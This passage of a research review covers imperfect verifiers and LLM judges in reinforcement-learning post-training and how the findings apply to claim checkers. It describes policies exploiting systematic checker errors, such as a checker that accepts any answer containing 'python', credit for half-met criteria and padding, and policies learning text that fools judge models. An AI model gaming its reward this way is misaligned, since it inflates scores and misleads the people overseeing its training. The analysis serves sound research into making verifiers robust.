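The type of error also matters. The predecessor to the cheap-verifier study, *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), corrupted the results of programming tests at random. When the tests wrongly passed 30% of bad programs and wrongly failed 30% of good ones, the best reward during training was 0.869, compared with 0.892 when both rates were 5%. A policy cannot learn to trigger a random error. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) used errors with a fixed trigger, such as a checker that accepts any answer containing the word "python". Some of these errors made training collapse. When the same trigger worked only half the time, the policy stopped exploiting it.

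*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, concludes that the harm depends less on how often a verifier errs than on whether the policy can find and reproduce the error. This agrees with the result that the exposure measure predicted which planted flaws a policy would exploit. The survey's conclusion also suggests why a single agreement score is a poor guide. For example, accepting a compound criterion when only half of it is met is a systematic error, and a policy that lists many half-finished points will trigger it often.

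A strong judge may also be fooled by the same answers as the verifier it is supposed to check. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained smaller judges on preferences from GPT-OSS-120B. Policies trained with reasoning judges then scored well with GPT-OSS-120B partly because they had learned to write text that fooled it and other judges. Both of the main studies used language models for their final scores, so neither can rule out that its scores were inflated in this way.

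### What carries over to checkers that search

The errors in judging should carry over most directly to claim verification. Accepting an answer that meets only part of a compound criterion resembles accepting a claim when the evidence supports only half of it, and matching on topic led verifiers to accept wrong page citations. A policy trained on a claim checker could therefore exploit these weaknesses over a long training run, and a more careful verifier should slow it down. None of these experiments tested this with retrieved evidence.

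The rubric result also applies to claim checkers, though the gap is different. The medical rubrics rewarded completeness and hardly checked whether the rest of the answer was true. A claim checker tests truth but not relevance, so even a better one would have rewarded the answer about Leon Wildes. Combining claim checks with a rubric could cover both gaps, provided that the rubric penalizes padding.

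The finding about cheap verifiers applies only to the judging step. A small model may well be enough when a passage plainly states or contradicts a claim, and the hand audit of VeriScore's verifier is encouraging for ordinary text. But a stronger verifier does not correct misleading search results. Money saved on the verifier might be better spent on search or a second source collection, although no study has compared these options.

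Both diagnostics would need changes to work for claim checking. The exploitation rate relies on each prompt's criteria staying fixed throughout training, but a policy writes new claims each time it answers. A claim-checking version could measure, at each checkpoint, the share of accepted claims that a reference verifier rejects using evidence from its own search. The self-internalization gap requires showing the policy a rubric. Retrieved documents might replace the rubric, but the gap would then measure how closely the policy's answers from memory follow those documents, including any errors in them.
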